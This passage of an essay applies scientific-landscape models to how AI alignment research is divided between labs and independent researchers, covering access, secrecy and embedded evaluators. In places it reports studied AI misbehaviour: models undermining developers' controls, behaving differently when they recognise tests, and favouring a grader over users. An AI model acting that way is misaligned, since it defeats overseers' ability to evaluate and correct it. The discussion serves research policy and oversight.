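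Douglas adds that outsiders can be reluctant to offend the labs. Douglas says that Coefficient Giving has never directly funded campaigns for a pause in AI development, and that junior safety researchers hold back from criticizing frontier companies. These are one person's observations, and they concern political strategy more than choice of research topic. Still, someone who won't criticize a lab for fear of losing a future job may also hesitate to spend two years on an approach the lab considers hopeless.

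Researchers' career moves make it even harder to treat the two groups as different types of scientist. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Wang interned at OpenAI, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and then returned to OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Benton left Anthropic for METR. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains Joe Carlsmith's decision to leave the field's largest funder and help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. If labs hired only followers, these people would have had to change how they chose problems when they changed jobs.

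### Should safety researchers leave the labs?

In an October 2026 article, Bengio asked safety researchers at AI companies to leave. He argues that their work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He writes that LawZero answers to no shareholders and lacks time and people. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and concedes that they have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does".

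The writer Scott Alexander opposed a stronger version of this advice, called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he wants to keep a fallback plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. That plan needs good safety researchers inside the leading companies. Alexander also supports a global pause, so the disagreement is about what to do without one.

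In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. But Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between the two positions are smaller than they first appear. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects more strongly to the fallback plan, which it considers functionally the same as an openly domineering plan based on the idea that we are the good guys and so should get there first.

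The two sides disagree about whether a safety researcher's presence makes a company more careful or merely helps it go faster, and neither side's case depends much on who explores new approaches. Leaving could still change what people work on, depending on where they go. Someone who joins LawZero moves to an approach with few people on it. Benton went to METR, which is in one of the most crowded parts of the field outside the labs, though it may well be the right place for someone who wants to hold companies to account.

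## What do the models imply for dividing alignment work?

The models don't establish how many mavericks alignment research needs. The best number depends on conditions that nobody has measured for alignment, such as the resources needed to try something new. But considering these conditions shows where the labels "maverick" and "follower" are misleading, and some of the resulting advice doesn't depend on any single simulation.

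Nobody appears to have applied an epistemic landscape model to AI safety. Asaria and colleagues borrow the maverick and follower roles for their society of AI agents, but its first projects were about pretraining. Any advice for alignment therefore comes from comparing the models' assumptions with the field, not from simulating the field.

### What a new approach costs

In Pöyhönen's version of the original model, a ten-step wait at each new patch was enough to end the mavericks' lead. In alignment, the wait depends on the kind of work. A mathematician with a new definition of corrigibility needs little more than time, though she may wait months for useful criticism. Someone who wants to change how a company trains its models needs a large model and the computers to train it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to AI companies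 and richer, faster nonprofits, as one would expect if much of the exploring has become expensive.

AI may be lowering these costs. METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

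AI favors exploration only if it speeds up unfamiliar work more than familiar work. In Pöyhönen's experiment, how well mavericks do relative to followers depends on how much longer a new approach takes than a familiar one, so halving the time for both gives mavericks no advantage. AI could plausibly help more with unfamiliar work, for example by letting the mathematician run experiments that she couldn't have programmed herself. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and a new alignment approach often lacks a clear test of success.

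For now, cost is a reason for independent researchers to do exploration that needs little computing power and for labs to do exploration that needs frontier models, but it does not justify lab teams leaving exploration to outsiders.

### A maverick by lack of access

Thoma found that dividing labor helps more when scientists can see and move farther across the landscape. How far an alignment researcher can move depends partly on which AI models she can use.

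Pöyhönen's adoption rule, under which an agent adopts a colleague's approach if the gain per step exceeds the agent's threshold, can illustrate this. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab's approach would raise the significance of two researchers' work by 80 each. One has access to the lab's models and needs 8 steps to adopt the approach. The other is an outsider who needs 40, because she has to find a similar open model, rebuild the lab's tools and work out details the lab hasn't published.

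- With access: 80 ÷ 8 = 10 per step
- Without access: 80 ÷ 40 = 2 per step

Both have a threshold of 5, so the first adopts the lab's approach and the outsider keeps searching on her own. The two follow the same rule and are equally willing to copy, though anyone who saw only their choices would take the outsider for a maverick. If access cut her journey to fewer than 16 steps, she would adopt the approach too.

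Pöyhönen describes each agent's threshold as a "cone of vision" that is narrow for individualists and broad for scientists who readily learn from others. Temperament changes the width of this cone, and access to frontier models changes how far away the lab's approach is, since an approach is defined to include the researcher's instruments. Two people with the same question and theory therefore occupy different patches if only one of them can use a frontier model.

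Even a high threshold may come from a scientist's circumstances rather than her temperament. Pöyhönen lists expected career length among the factors that might determine it. An outsider with a six-month grant has good reason to prefer quick results of her own to spending a long time moving towards someone else's approach.

With access, therefore, outsiders who had avoided the lab's approach only because it took too long to reach would adopt it, and the field would lose some of its variety. A funder who wants to preserve that variety would have to support people who would choose a different approach even with access.

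### Who gets inside

Outside testers have had some access to unreleased models for several years, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions and release candidates of its o3 model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

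Two arrangements in the autumn of 2026 went further. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups with narrower assignments:

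- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce is spending six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.
- Goodfire is using interpretability to monitor and debug training.

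OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but critics say the program falls short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) made the same point about standards two months earlier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program but agrees that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise.

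These programs make it easier for a few small teams to get access to frontier models, mostly so that they can check what a lab has done. METR has some freedom to explore, because it sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But the programs don't improve access for an independent researcher with an unusual idea and a one-year grant.

### When results stay unpublished

The models assume that scientists can see at least some of what their colleagues have done, which isn't true when work is kept secret. Alignment is a small field, but its labs don't publish everything they learn.

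Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

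Secrecy leads to duplication. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a topic has 100 possible approaches, and that a lab has tried 30 and published 10. To an outside researcher, 90 approaches look new, but the lab has already tried 20 of them. If she picks one of those 90 at random, she has a 22% chance of repeating the lab's work. Unpublished failures are especially wasteful, since she might spend a year on an approach that the lab abandoned after a month. Google DeepMind's report on the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders was valuable partly because it gave others this kind of warning.

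Labs also keep more of their results secret than independents do, so lab teams can build on independents' work more easily than independents can build on theirs. That alone could make labs look like followers and independents look like mavericks, even if both were equally eager to learn from others.

Some duplication is useful. In Huang's simulations, rechecking other people's results helped when measurements were moderately noisy. But two teams that repeat each other's work in secret can't compare their results, so they spend effort on a replication without learning from it. METR's access to Anthropic made a useful comparison possible. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already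 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Slower communication sometimes prevents herding, as it did among Brackbill and Centola's data scientists. This is only a limited argument for secrecy, because the slow groups in that experiment still shared their solutions with a few neighbors in every round, so good ideas could spread, while an unpublished lab result may never reach anyone.

The new evaluation agreements are a partial remedy. According to Syzov, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are stricter about conversations. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but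 Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused.

A conclusion without its evidence is like knowing a patch's height but not how to reach it. That may be enough to warn a maverick away, but a follower can't build on it. Because the agreements concern the risks of particular AI models, they reveal little about how many alignment methods the labs have tried and dropped.

### Is alignment a rugged problem?

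Alignment is probably a rugged landscape, because its parts interact. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the risk from a model often depends as much on how its company handles it as on the model itself, such as whether the company monitors every use and how it responds to worrying behavior. A training method that makes a model slightly less likely to misbehave may be enough if the company monitors every copy but useless if it monitors only half of them.

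Training methods also interact with the tests used to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. A training method can therefore score well because the model behaves better or because it has become better at recognizing tests. A researcher who improves the training but leaves the tests alone may climb towards the wrong peak, a method that mainly teaches models to recognize tests.

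These interactions are a reason to be cautious about borrowing only one part of an approach. A monitor that an independent group developed on a small open model might fail on a lab's model for reasons nobody could identify from the original paper. The lab should try the monitor with its own training and tests before relying on it, much as Ana should run a pilot before adopting Ben's experiment.

The number of choices in test design also favors pooling results. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said there are so many ways to design test scenarios that no team could explore all the productive ideas alone, VentureBeat reported.

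Interactions show that the landscape isn't smooth, but not how many peaks it has, so they don't justify borrowing a number from Pöyhönen. In that model, communities on rugged landscapes did best when 10% to 20% of their members were individual learners, which would be 60 to 120 people in a field with about 600 technical researchers. But on the most rugged landscapes, every kind of community made little progress.

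### Approaches that run out, and models that change

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an alignment approach has been exhausted or was never very good. Google DeepMind's team cut back on sparse autoencoders a little over two years after the first encouraging test. Researchers may have already collected the easy results, or the approach may have been less promising than it looked.

If approaches run out quickly, lack of access is a bigger disadvantage. Suppose ten lab researchers work on the approach in the earlier illustration, and each collects 1% of what remains in every step. After 8 steps, when the colleague with access arrives, about 45% is left. After 40 steps, when the outsider would arrive, less than 2% is left. The outsider would be right to go elsewhere, even if her threshold were low enough for her to set out for this approach.

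New AI models complicate this because they can restore an approach's value as well as reduce it. A good method for detecting deception is worth using again on each new model, so one successful study doesn't exhaust its value. But new models can also make an approach less useful, as when the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models became harder to monitor. Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what users ask for, so a method that works early in training may not work later.

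Avin's landscape also changes, but through the scientists' own discoveries. In alignment, much of the change comes from companies making their models more capable, whatever alignment researchers do. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice their earlier pace, old results may become unreliable sooner.

Suppose an approach failed on the AI models of 2023 but would work on those of 2026. Neither mavericks nor followers would go back to it, just as they wouldn't if the first report had been wrong. The researcher most likely to discover that it now works is one who ignores the old report or notices which model it was about.

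A changing landscape is also a reason for some people to work on something other than the current best approach, since the next good one may appear elsewhere. In Avin's simulations, lotteries did well partly because new hills appeared at random places. New opportunities in alignment may be easier to predict, at least for people who can study the next model before its release. If so, early access is more valuable and random exploration somewhat less valuable.

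If very powerful AI is only a few years away, concentrating on the best approaches already known may also make sense, because converging quickly works better in several of the models when the search is short.

### When researchers disagree about progress

Most of the models assume that everyone ranks approaches alike, but alignment researchers sometimes disagree about whether a result is progress at all. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more capable over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If so, some of the field's best-known successes may have made the overall problem worse.

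Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape can't represent harmful discoveries because its lowest value is zero, so the worst a maverick can do is waste time. In alignment, an explorer might find a technique that makes dangerous systems easier to build, and publishing it would help others use it. This risk is the best argument for some secrecy, but it applies only to particular results, not to everything a lab would like to keep from its competitors.

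Disagreement about ordinary, harmless approaches is easier to handle. It makes reports of rejected approaches more useful, as in Michelini and Osorio's model, and it spreads researchers across different approaches without anyone trying to be original. Alignment may therefore need fewer deliberate mavericks than a field in which everyone agrees, unless a few funders impose their own standard of progress. A funder can reduce that risk by funding some people who disagree with it about what counts as progress.

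### Advice that depends on one model, and advice that doesn't

Several recommendations look precise but depend on a particular set of assumptions.

| Advice | Main source | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid what others have tried | Weisberg and Muldoon | First results are unreliable, or new AI models change what works |
| Make 20% to 50% of researchers explorers | Thoma | Researchers can't see or move far |
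| Keep 10% to 20% of researchers independent of the crowd | Pöyhönen | The search is short, or approaches run out very quickly |
| Slow the spread of results | Lazer and Friedman | Researchers don't all copy the leader |
| Draw some grants by lot | Avin | Most applicants come from existing groups |

The advice to keep several approaches going at once is more robust. It holds in Thoma's, Pöyhönen's, Wu's and Avin's models, even though their agents follow very different rules, and it doesn't require anyone to have a maverick's temperament. The main exception is in Pöyhönen's model, where social learners did best by crowding together when the search was short and approaches ran out slowly.

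It is also fairly safe to say that researchers should hear about more than the leading approach. When sharing did harm in the models, it was usually because too many agents copied the same success too soon, as in Brackbill and Centola's fast-sharing groups. Publishing failures and second-best results gives researchers more places to start from.

A lab could publish a list of the alignment approaches it has tried and dropped, with the model it used for each and a sentence on what went wrong. Independent researchers could then avoid repeating these failures, or retry an approach if a new model made that worthwhile. The lab wouldn't have to reveal how it trains its models, but it would have to leave out anything dangerous, and its competitors would learn something about its priorities.
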